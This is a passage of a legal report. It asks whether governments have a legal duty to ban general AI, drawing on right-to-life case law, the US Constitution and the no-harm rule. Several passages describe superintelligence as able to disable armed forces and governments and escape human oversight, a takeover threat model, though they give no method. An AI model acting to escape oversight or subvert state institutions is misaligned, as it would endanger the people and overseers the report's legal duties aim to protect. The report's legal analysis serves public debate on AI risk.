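# Whether governments have a legal duty to prohibit the development of general AI

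## What the question asks

Lawyers widely accept that a state has a duty to protect its people from threats to their lives and territory. Some leading scientists and heads of AI companies warn that general AI, meaning AI that can outdo people at most intellectual work, would be such a threat, and lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed laws against building it. A government may choose to ban a technology it thinks dangerous, but it is harder to say whether existing law ever obliges governments to ban general AI.

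The answer depends largely on what "AI", "ban" and "duty" mean. People use "AI" for both a chatbot and a machine that could overpower an army, and "ban" for both a criminal offence and a temporary pause. When they say a government has a "duty", they may mean only that it ought to do something.

### Three kinds of AI

General-purpose AI is an AI model that can perform many different tasks, and it is already on sale. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology, defines it as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The text appears in *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator. The Act's *Recital 99*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, as the typical example.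 Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a fact sheet from New Zealand, lists the models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples.

A ban on general-purpose AI would therefore reach products in daily use and the models behind them. The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds hardware, other software and a user interface to the model; *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason. Many systems can depend on one model, so banning the model would also remove all of them.

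Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. It has no settled legal definition. The definition in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty, requires human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", not just in one narrow field. The US Congress has used the term in a statute without defining it. Lawfare, a legal publication, says the term is commonly understood to mean AI that could automate most of the job functions that need human thinking today. A system could match people at a wide variety of tasks and still be unable to do most jobs, so a court would have to know which definition it was applying.

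Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans across most tasks, but drafters have defined it in two ways. Some compare its performance with that of people. Miotti's draft treaty, for example, covers AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". Others define it by the harm it could do to the state. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a draft of the UK bill by ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for a ban. It sets no required level of intelligence and defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal, also defines superintelligence by the threat to national security and the escape from human oversight.

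The definition of superintelligence affects what an advocate of a ban has to prove. If it means a system that can disable the state, then it is dangerous by definition, and the advocate has to show that somebody is likely to build one. If it means a system that outperforms people, it is easier to recognise, but the advocate still has to show that it is dangerous.

Small changes of wording can also change which kind of AI a ban would cover. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the US bill that they sponsor, cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. In The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, an account of the bill as introduced, the definition refers to AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, so this part of it would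 not cover a system that only equals people. Gizmodo calls both AGI and superintelligence nebulous terms. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a British minister's written answer to Parliament, acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" around the two but insisted that their possible development "must be taken seriously".

Most current proposals for a ban cover only superintelligence. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that this is true of the British and American bills. Miotti's 2023 draft would have prohibited human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, but in 2026, writing in Persuasion as head of ControlAI, he called for a prohibition on superintelligence alone.

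This report uses "general AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence where a point holds for both, but the law may treat them differently. A state might have a duty to ban superintelligence, a duty to license AGI, and no duty to do more about today's chatbots than about other consumer products.

### Bans and conditions

A prohibition forbids an activity outright, while a restriction allows it on conditions. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are restrictions, because companies that comply may go on building and selling their models. According to the European Commission, companies whose models carry systemic risks must evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

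Licences work similarly, except that the developer must get permission first. Under the US bill, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

A capability limit permits or forbids a system according to what it can do. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and suggested that the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one shared metric. It asked other developers to commit to the limits, so no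 government would have to enforce them. A legislature could still write a similar limit into law.

Computing caps are harder to classify. Miotti's draft treaty counts floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs when it trains a model on data. It has two thresholds:

- Above 10^24 operations, states would prohibit development altogether.
- Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers could proceed if they showed that they followed suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments.

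The draft therefore bans the largest projects and restricts mid-sized ones. For a company with a very large project, the cap would amount to a ban, though AI development in general could continue. Because computing power was only a proxy for capability, Miotti also banned AGI and superintelligence by name, and he expected the thresholds to need lowering as better algorithms got more out of each operation. The American lawmakers have since proposed a more permissive threshold. According to The Standard, the House bill's pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which Miotti's outright ban began.

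A pause forbids an activity until a date arrives or a condition holds. The pause in the US bill would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. One can call that a temporary prohibition or a restriction with a very strict condition, but for a legal duty the name matters less than whether the rule ends and on what terms. Even Miotti's ban above the higher threshold allowed an international agency to lift it on compelling evidence that people could build and deploy such systems safely.

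A rule must also specify which stage it applies to. Development means making a system, deployment means putting it into service, and use is what people then do with it. Miotti's treaty lists development, deployment, transfer, possession and use separately. ControlAI's draft bill has one offence for developing superintelligence and another for deploying or operating it. By contrast, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

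For most products, it makes sense to focus regulation on the market, because they harm few people before they leave the factory. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence think that the danger would start sooner. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the UK bill, told Parliament that superintelligence would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. If he is right, a rule that applies only from deployment comes too late. But a rule on deployment or use might be enough if the main danger lies in what people do with a finished system, and the state could then leave development unregulated.

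### Duty, morality and power

A state has a legal duty to act when inaction would break the law. A moral duty is what the state ought to do, regardless of the law. A legal power lets the state act if it chooses.

Arguments for a ban often establish only that it is a moral duty or good policy. In his Persuasion essay, Miotti writes that governments "should pursue this prohibition urgently". He reasons that no technical method is in sight for keeping control of machines vastly more capable than people, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is still narrow enough for governments to monitor. If he is right on both counts, a ban may well be wise, and a government that refuses one may deserve blame, but that alone does not show that the government is breaking any law.

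A government's power to ban general AI does not by itself create a duty to do so. The UK Parliament, for example, can make developing superintelligence a crime by majority vote, but it is not obliged to merely because it can. In September 2026 the British government declined to support the proposed ban but left open narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The Trump administration has gone further. According to The Standard, its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. These are policy choices for voters to judge if governments have only a power to act, but they might be unlawful if governments have a duty to act.

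Statements of principle also leave the question open. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records Andy Burnham's view that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". A government could try to honour this political commitment with a ban, a licensing scheme or compulsory testing.

A legal duty needs a source, and there are four main places to look:

- A treaty binds the states that agree to it, and many states have joined human rights treaties that protect the right to life.
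- Custom, meaning a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law, can bind a state that has signed nothing.
- A constitution can oblige a country's own parliament and government to protect life.
- A statute, which is ordinary legislation, can require ministers and public bodies to act.

The statute in which Congress mentioned AGI shows how limited such a requirement can be. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, summarises this part of the annual US defence act. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading, analyse the risks and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. This is a legal duty to study and plan for advanced AI, and the Pentagon could fully meet it without any prohibition on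 AI development.

A legislature can usually repeal its own statutes, so a statute is a weak basis for the claim that the legislature itself must ban something. Anyone making that claim will normally need to rely on a treaty, custom or a constitution.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a duty to ban comes down to five claims:

1. States owe a legal duty to protect life and territory.
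2. General AI is a danger of the kind that triggers this duty.
3. Nothing short of prohibition would discharge the duty.
4. No competing right or duty defeats it.
5. Some body can hold the state to it.

Premise 1 is a legal claim that requires a positive obligation, meaning a state's legal duty to take steps to protect people, beyond refraining from harming them itself. Premise 2 mixes law with fact. It depends on how probable and imminent a danger must be before the obligation applies, and on whether general AI meets that standard. Together the premises give the state a duty to take some action.

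Premise 3 is the step from a duty to do "something" to a duty to impose a ban. To establish it, an advocate must show that licences, capability limits, computing caps and temporary pauses would all be inadequate, and explain how a national ban would protect a country's people if developers elsewhere continued. Premise 4 concerns the considerations against a ban, including the freedom to do research and the benefits, such as new medicines, that people might lose.

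Premises 1 to 4 would be enough to show that a government that permits general AI is breaking the law. Premise 5 concerns whether anyone can do something about it. These are separate questions because a legal duty can exist even when no court can enforce it, as is common between states.

The argument has to be made separately for each kind of AI, because each raises a difficulty for a different premise. For general-purpose AI, the difficulty is with premise 4, because people already rely on these products. Superintelligence has no such users, but premise 2 then depends on a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet. AGI has no agreed definition, so it is hard to say what the state would have to forbid under premise 3.

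Someone who believes that governments have an enforceable duty to ban general AI must accept all five premises.

Someone who believes in a duty only to regulate accepts premises 1 and 2 but usually rejects premise 3, because the state must act but conditions on development could be enough. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a duty to regulate under the right to life. One can also reach this position by rejecting premise 4 instead, on the view that only a ban would give full protection but it would restrict other rights too much, so the state must protect people as well as it can through regulation. Premise 5 still holds in a weaker form, since the enforcing body would only have to check that the state has adequate rules.

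The answer that no enforceable duty exists can mean two things. The first is that only premise 5 fails, so the state has a duty but no institution can make it perform that duty. The second is that premise 1 or premise 2 fails, because the duty to protect does not extend to threats of this sort or because the danger is too uncertain to trigger it. On either view, a government could still ban superintelligence if it wanted to, but citizens who wanted a ban when their government did not would have to win one through politics.

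## The state's duty to protect life and territory

Premise 1 is that states have a legal duty to protect life and territory. Courts and treaty bodies have developed a duty to protect life, though American judges have refused to find one in the US Constitution. The law on territory mostly gives governments powers, and the clearest duty it imposes on them is owed to other states.

### Protection in return for obedience

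The idea that a state must protect its people is older than any human rights treaty. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant fear of violent death, and would therefore agree to obey a sovereign who could keep them safe. In his view, their obligation to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people set up a government to preserve their lives, liberties and possessions. The government holds its power on trust for that purpose, and the people may replace it if it betrays the trust.

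Under either theory, people obey a government because it protects them, so they have a serious complaint if it lets a company build an AI that could kill them or overthrow the state.

Hobbes and Locke were explaining what makes a government legitimate, and neither offered a legal remedy for when a government fails. Hobbes's sovereign makes no contract with his subjects, so he cannot break one, and he answers only to God. Locke thought that no judge on earth could settle a dispute between a people and a legislature that had betrayed them, so the people must judge for themselves and, in the last resort, resist. A legal rule needs a recognised source and must specify roughly what the state has to do and for whom, and a theory of legitimacy meets neither condition.

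In *Mutasa v. Attorney-General*, reported in 1980, a man detained by the breakaway government of Rhodesia sued the British Crown, arguing that it owed him protection in return for his allegiance. The judge held that the English courts could not enforce such a duty. An enforceable duty therefore has to come from more recent law.

### The right to life in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, contains the best-developed version of the duty. Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary by the court's staff that does not bind the judges, identifies two main obligations in the article. The state must not take life intentionally, with a few exceptions, and it must protect life by law. It must also investigate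 possible breaches of either obligation.

The duty to protect is a positive obligation. *Asserting the Right to Life*, a law article on industrial risks, traces the court's first clear statement on positive obligations to *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), a case about family life. The court later applied these obligations to cases involving deaths.

The leading case on dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul. When the tip opened in the early 1970s, the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away, but a slum later grew around it, with some homes fifty metres from the refuse. In May 1991, court-appointed experts reported that the rotting waste was producing methane, which can explode when mixed with air, and that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. The prime minister's environment office urged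 the local authorities to fix the problems. Three councils, including the city's, asked a court to set the report aside but did not pursue the request. When the district's mayor went to court in August 1992 to have the tip closed temporarily, the city opposed him.

On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and the waste slid onto the houses below. It killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

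The Turkish government warned the judges against reading Article 2 too broadly. It argued that if the state had to answer for every accident, merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might amount to a violation. The judges replied that the obligation covers "any activity, whether public or not", that may put the right to life at stake, especially industrial activities. They weigh how harmful the activity is, how uncertain the risk was and who caused it when deciding whether the state did enough. A dangerous technology can therefore fall within Article 2 fairly easily, but a breach is harder to prove.

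Under the judgment, a state must have regulations for a dangerous activity that suit its special features and the level of risk to life. These must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and must compel everyone concerned to take practical steps to protect people. The public has a right to information about the risks. The state must also have procedures for finding faults in the process and errors by the people in charge.

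If a state treated the development of general AI as a dangerous activity, this list would plausibly require a permit before a company trains a very large model, security rules to stop thieves from copying it, and inspectors with access to the laboratory. None of these is a ban, although the authority issuing permits would presumably need the power to refuse one.

Turkey lost because its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living near the tip, which is the court's test for when officials must act. The judges accepted that they should not choose the best policy for Istanbul's slums, and that the law must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. But they thought that a gas-extraction system, which the regulations already required, could have been effective if installed in time, without using too much public money.

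The case is a good precedent for the claim that states must regulate dangerous industries, but the tip differed from an AI laboratory in several ways. The experts understood how methane explodes and could point to the homes in danger. A gas pipe was a known way to reduce the risk, while experts have agreed on no equivalent that would make superintelligence safe. Turkey's position was also worse because public authorities had set up and authorised the site themselves, whereas private companies build most advanced AI.

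The court found a second breach in Turkey's response to the explosion. Turkish courts had given two mayors suspended fines of about 9.70 euros each, for negligence in their duties and not for endangering life. Article 2 requires an effective official response to such deaths, partly to deter officials from ignoring future warnings. This deterrent is of little use against a catastrophe that might leave no one to investigate it.

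The duty also covers natural dangers. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case from Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus. According to the Council of Europe's *In practice, the right to life includes…*, mudslides had been recorded there every year since 1937. A mudslide damaged the town's protective dam in 1999. Over the following year, officials received four warnings, three from the state's own monitoring agency, which asked for repairs to the dam or at least for observation posts in the mountains to warn residents to leave. The authorities provided no money before the next mudslide season. In July 2000, mudslides killed eight people.

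Russia argued that the disaster was an act of God, but the European Court of Human Rights still found that Russia had violated Article 2. The court normally gives states considerable freedom to choose how they comply, known as the margin of appreciation. A state that fails to take one measure may still fulfil its duty by taking another. The judges therefore considered what else Russia had done to keep the town safe, such as restricting where people could build, and found that it had taken "no measures at all" up to the day of the disaster.

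*Budayeva* gives some support to advocates of an AI ban, because the court said that states deserve more leeway over weather events than over dangerous human activities, and AI is plainly one of the latter. But the same reasoning makes it hard to argue that states must adopt any particular measure. Russia lost because it did nothing, so a government with a licensing system, a testing institute and an emergency plan for AI would be in a much stronger position, even if campaigners thought all three inadequate.

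Article 2 can apply even when nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has examined complaints from people who had survived accidents or who faced a serious threat that had not yet materialised. In one case, the applicants complained that the authorities had excluded them from a witness protection programme. This matters for AI because a court that could act only after a catastrophe could not help prevent human extinction.

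The court has also applied the duty to new kinds of danger. According to the ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* was the first case in which the court applied the positive obligations under Article 2 to large-scale environmental pollution. General AI would not fall outside the Convention just because it is new.

### The right to life worldwide

Most countries outside Europe have accepted a similar duty under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. Article 6 requires the law to protect the right to life and prohibits "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of it. It does not mention technology, industry or private companies. The details come from the Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that monitors the treaty and publishes interpretations of its articles, called "general comments".

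In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee adopted *General comment No. 36*, which gives the Committee's current reading of Article 6. Three paragraphs of the comment bear most directly on AI.

Paragraph 7 requires states to exercise due diligence to protect people's lives against persons and entities whose conduct is not the state's own. A state meets this standard if it does what one could reasonably expect of it, even if people still die. The obligation extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate Article 6 by ignoring such a threat even when it causes no deaths.

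Paragraph 21 requires states to take reasonable, positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them. Most of its examples are traditional, such as protecting people from criminals and armed groups, but it also requires continuous supervision of private hospitals, transport companies and security firms. AI companies would fit fairly easily on that list.

Paragraph 26 is the broadest and weakest of the three. It says states "should" address general conditions in society that threaten life, such as gun violence, industrial accidents and pollution, whereas paragraph 21 says they are "obliged" to act. It also says states should draw up contingency plans for disasters, including radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services. Someone worried about AI could reasonably ask for such a plan, but it would only prepare the country for a disaster, without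 forbidding anyone to cause one.

The legal weight of a general comment is disputed. The treaty binds its parties, but the Committee's comments do not bind them in the same way, because no state has agreed to obey whatever the Committee writes. The Committee's own chair, Yuval Shany, called the new comment "a rich and authoritative statement" of the obligations, according to IDPC's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment* (2018), a copy of the UN press release on a drug-policy network's website.

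In the *Diallo* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, said that it was not obliged to follow the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but should give it great weight. Governments are less deferential. The United States, for example, objected in writing to several parts of the draft of General Comment 36, including the passages on private actors and on people outside a state's territory. General Comment 36 is therefore good evidence of what Article 6 means, and a government that rejects it should explain why, but it does not itself create new duties.

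Lawyers have only recently begun to apply this material to AI. In *Agora*, an introduction to a set of journal articles on AI and the right to life, Sancin (2024) noted that in-depth research on the connection did not yet exist. The articles that followed dealt mainly with topics such as autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid and space, not with the loss of control over a superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2025 by arguing for a duty to regulate based on the risk of human extinction. They apply established law to a new problem and do not report any court's decision.

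### Why the duty falls on states and not on companies

Human rights treaties place duties on governments rather than on the companies building AI, because states write the treaties and only states are parties to them. A person can bring a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights against the United Kingdom, for example, but not against Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory in London. A factory owner who negligently poisons a town may commit a crime and owe compensation under national law, but he does not breach the European Convention on Human Rights, though the state may have done so by failing to regulate him.

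Human rights treaties therefore bind companies only indirectly. The treaty obliges the state to protect people, and the state then passes a law that binds the company. If the state passes no such law, the company has broken no legal duty under the treaty, however dangerous its work. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding.

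A state's duty to protect life can extend to people abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee says in General Comment 36 (paragraph 22) that a state must take measures to ensure that companies based in its territory act consistently with the right to life when their activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere. On this reading, the United States would owe some care to people in Kenya or Brazil whom an American AI system might kill. The United States disputes this reading, among others.

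This two-step structure lets governments choose the kind of law that binds the company. The treaty does not specify whether it should be a criminal ban, a licence or a rule on liability, so the duty to protect does not directly create a duty to prohibit.

### Germany and the United States

National constitutions differ sharply on whether the state must protect people from one another. Germany and the United States are near the two extremes.

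Article 2(2) of the German constitution, the Basic Law, gives everyone the right to life and physical integrity. In 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. It held that the state must not only refrain from taking life but also protect life, including unborn life, against unlawful interference by others. German lawyers call this a *Schutzpflicht*, or duty to protect. It binds the legislature as well as the police, so in principle the constitution can require parliament to pass a law.

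The court soon showed how much freedom the duty leaves the government. In 1977 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, and threatened to kill him unless the government released eleven prisoners. Schleyer's son asked the court to order the release. The judges agreed that the state had a duty to protect Schleyer's life, but said it also had a duty to protect everyone else, whom the freed prisoners might endanger. They left the choice of means to the government, which refused to release the prisoners, and the kidnappers killed Schleyer.

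The Schleyer case weighs against the view that a duty to protect life dictates a particular action. The threat to an identified person was almost as certain and imminent as a threat can be, yet the court declined to choose the measure. In later cases, the court added a minimum-protection test, under which protection must not fall below an effective minimum.

American courts have taken the opposite view. Over two years, county social workers in Wisconsin received reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. They recorded their suspicions but left him in his father's custody. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. His mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deprive any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law.

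In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the claim 6–3. It held that the clause limits what the state may do to people but does not guarantee them any minimum level of safety. The state must protect people it has locked up or otherwise prevented from looking after themselves, but Joshua was in his father's care. The Court added that the people of Wisconsin could pass a law if they wanted officials to be liable in such cases.

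*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) rejected another argument for a constitutional duty to protect. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, and a Colorado statute appeared to require the police to enforce such orders. In 1999 he took their three daughters. She called the police repeatedly, but they did not look for him, and he murdered the girls. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional entitlement to have the police enforce the order, because even a law under which officers "shall" make an arrest normally leaves them some discretion.

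In 2011 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors human rights in the Americas, reached a different conclusion under international law. It found that the United States had failed to act with due diligence and had violated the girls' right to life. The Commission can only make recommendations to the United States, and the Supreme Court's ruling stands.

It would be very difficult to persuade judges who reject claims like Joshua DeShaney's to order Congress to ban superintelligence. DeShaney was one child in known danger from one man, and officials had a file on his case. A plaintiff who feared a future AI system would face a more speculative danger, shared with everyone else in the country.

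Many lower federal courts, however, allow a claim when officials themselves create a danger or make it worse. They rely on a remark in *DeShaney* that the state had played no part in creating the danger to Joshua. A plaintiff might try this argument if a federal agency built a dangerous system itself. But the Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine, and the courts that accept it generally require conduct that "shocks the conscience".

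The Covenant does not fill the gap in American courts. The United States ratified it in 1992 with a declaration that its main articles were not self-executing, which means that judges cannot apply them unless Congress passes a law to put them into effect. The Supreme Court relied on that declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) when it said that the Covenant did not itself create obligations that federal courts could enforce. Despite the declaration, the United States still owes the duty under Article 6 to the treaty's other parties.

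This limitation is serious for AI because American companies build many of the most advanced models. China, the other leading developer, signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 6 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. The duty to protect life is therefore strongest in Europe, where companies build fewer of these systems, and weakest in the United States and China, where a ban would matter most.

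Premise 1 still holds in a reduced form. The United States has a duty under international law to protect life from private threats, but it has no constitutional duty to do so that an American could enforce in an American court. *DeShaney* does not prevent Congress from banning superintelligence, and a European government cannot use American law to excuse neglecting its own obligations.

### Defending territory

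The law treats life and territory differently, though people often mention them together as the two things a government exists to defend. A person has a right to life and can claim protection for it, but has no individual right to the security of the national territory.

In Britain, defending the realm is traditionally a power of the Crown, and judges seldom review how ministers use it. In *China Navigation Co. v. Attorney-General* (1932), a shipping company challenged the government's demand that it pay for soldiers to guard its ships against pirates off the Chinese coast. The Court of Appeal held that the Crown had no legal duty to provide military protection to British subjects abroad, so it could charge for it. The GCHQ case of 1984 concerned a ban on trade unions at an intelligence agency. The House of Lords wanted evidence that national security was the real reason for the ban, but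 accepted that the government was the proper judge of what national security required.

Because of this deference, courts would probably be sympathetic to a minister who restricted AI projects on national security grounds and reject a citizen's claim seeking to force the minister to do so.

The text of the US Constitution imposes a duty to protect the states. Article IV, Section 4 says that the United States "shall protect each of them against Invasion". In the 1990s several states sued the federal government under this clause, claiming that it had failed to stop illegal immigration. The courts rejected all of these claims, treating the matter as a political question, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. In *Padavan v. United States* (1996), a federal appeals court added that an invasion means armed hostility from another political entity.

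Article IV, Section 4 of the US Constitution requires the federal government to protect the states against invasion. A superintelligence built by a Californian company would not obviously count as an invasion, and a court would probably treat Alex Sobel's "rogue power" as a metaphor. The section also requires protection against "domestic Violence", which better describes a danger from inside the country, but only when the state's legislature asks for it, or its governor if the legislature cannot meet. The clause gives ordinary residents no claim in either case.

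The strongest legal duty connected with territory is the no-harm rule, a rule of customary international law that obliges a state to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. It goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. A smelter at Trail, British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state has the right to let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay for the damage, although a private company had caused it.

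The *Trail Smelter* tribunal let the smelter keep operating, subject to emission limits and a detailed system of measuring instruments. The case is therefore a better precedent for placing strict conditions on AI than for banning it, although an advocate of a ban would reply that operators can turn down a smelter's output but might not be able to do the same with a superintelligence.

The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 gave the rule a wider basis. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government that knew a laboratory on its soil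 was about to release something dangerous to its neighbours would be in a similar position. The duty has since developed into one of using due diligence to prevent harm, as the court confirmed in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

The no-harm rule is useful to an advocate of a ban because it applies to the United States and China whatever human rights treaties they have joined. But each state owes the duty to other states, not to its own residents. Even the Washington State farmers harmed by the Trail smelter depended on their government to take up the case. If a company in California were building a dangerous superintelligence, Canada could invoke the rule against the United States, but Californians could not.

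## How certain a danger must be before the duty applies

Almost any activity could kill somebody, so a duty to protect life cannot cover every danger. Premise 2 depends partly on which dangers the law covers, and courts and treaty bodies disagree about this. Some require the threat to be immediate and aimed at particular people, a test that general AI does not meet. Others require only that a reasonable government could have foreseen the threat.

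### A real and immediate risk

The strictest test comes from a case about the police. In the 1980s Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police knew of several disturbing incidents, including graffiti about the boy, but did not detain the teacher. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed the boy's father.

The European Court of Human Rights set out its test in paragraph 116 of its 1998 judgment in *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (reproduced by Police Human Rights Resources). A state violates Article 2 if its authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" and failed to take measures that might reasonably have avoided it. The British government wanted a higher threshold of gross negligence or wilful disregard, which the judges rejected as too rigid. They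 also accepted that not every claimed risk creates a duty to act.

The Osmans lost on Article 2 by 17 votes to 3, according to Global Health Rights' case summary, *Osman v. United Kingdom*. They could not point to a decisive stage at which the police should have known that the family's lives were in immediate danger. The judges doubted that searching Paget-Lewis's home or seeking his detention under the Mental Health Act would have worked, and they did not blame the police for presuming him innocent.

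General AI would fairly easily satisfy the part of this test that concerns knowledge of the risk. Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the court has consistently tied these obligations to what the authorities know or ought to know about a risk, and governments cannot plausibly claim to be unaware of this one. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The other elements are much harder to satisfy, because a superintelligence would threaten everybody rather than an identified person, and a danger from a machine that nobody has built is hardly immediate.

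An advocate of regulation would answer that *Osman* is the wrong test. The court wrote it for police deciding whether to act against a particular suspect, whereas *Öneryıldız* requires states to regulate dangerous industries without waiting for a threat to a named person.

The court has also found a violation where the *Osman* test was not met. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), Finnish police interviewed a student who had posted videos of himself shooting, but they let him keep his pistol. The next day he killed ten people at his college. The court accepted that the police had no reason to expect an immediate attack on anyone in particular. It still found that Finland had violated Article 2, because seizing the gun would have been a reasonable precaution that hardly interfered with anybody's rights. This reasoning supports requiring inspections or incident reports at AI laboratories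 more than it supports a ban, which would interfere with many people's interests.

*Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997) was less favourable to people who fear a disaster. Residents near the Mühleberg nuclear power station wanted a court to review the government's decision to extend the plant's operating licence. The European Court of Human Rights held that they had not shown that the station exposed them to a serious, specific and imminent danger. Their claim concerned the right to a court hearing, not the right to life, but a campaigner against superintelligence would face the same difficulty, because both fear a disaster that might never happen.

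### Reasonably foreseeable threats

The test under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is looser. In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats" (paragraph 18). The wording does not require an identified victim or an imminent death.

A threat can be foreseeable without being probable. Engineers, for example, design spillways for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood because they can foresee that it would break the dam. The Committee has not said how probable a threat must be, so the threshold depends mostly on how "reasonably" is interpreted in the phrase "reasonably foreseeable".

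Under this test, one can argue that the United States is already violating Article 6. In 2023 the White House updated its national strategy for AI research and mentioned the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", so it would be hard for the government to call the danger unforeseeable. American companies have also said that they are trying to build AGI, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the prospect credible to officials and the public. If the threat is foreseeable, the United States must take adequate preventive measures, which would include at least the licensing and supervision that European judges expect for other dangerous activities.

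The argument is weakest where it moves from a government mentioning a risk to its having reason to expect it. One sentence in a research strategy proves that officials had thought of the danger, but not that they believed in it, since governments routinely list remote possibilities in their plans. The strategy also did not define "existential risk". A later administration might sincerely disagree with the sentence, and it could cite respected scientists who do. Still, the argument probably shows that the United States cannot plead ignorance, so it would have to explain why it found the warnings unpersuasive.

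### Toxic waste in Campania

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) shows how far a court can relax a strict test while keeping its wording. From the late 1980s, criminal groups and businesses dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in the Terra dei Fuochi ("land of fires"), an area of Campania in southern Italy where about 2.9 million people live. A parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates there in 1996. Studies in 2004 and 2005 found more cancers and deaths in the polluted areas but did not establish that the waste had caused them. In 2011 the US Navy gave precautionary instructions to its staff around Naples.

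Italy accepted that the waste contained carcinogens. Its defence was that nobody had proved that the pollution had made any particular applicant ill.

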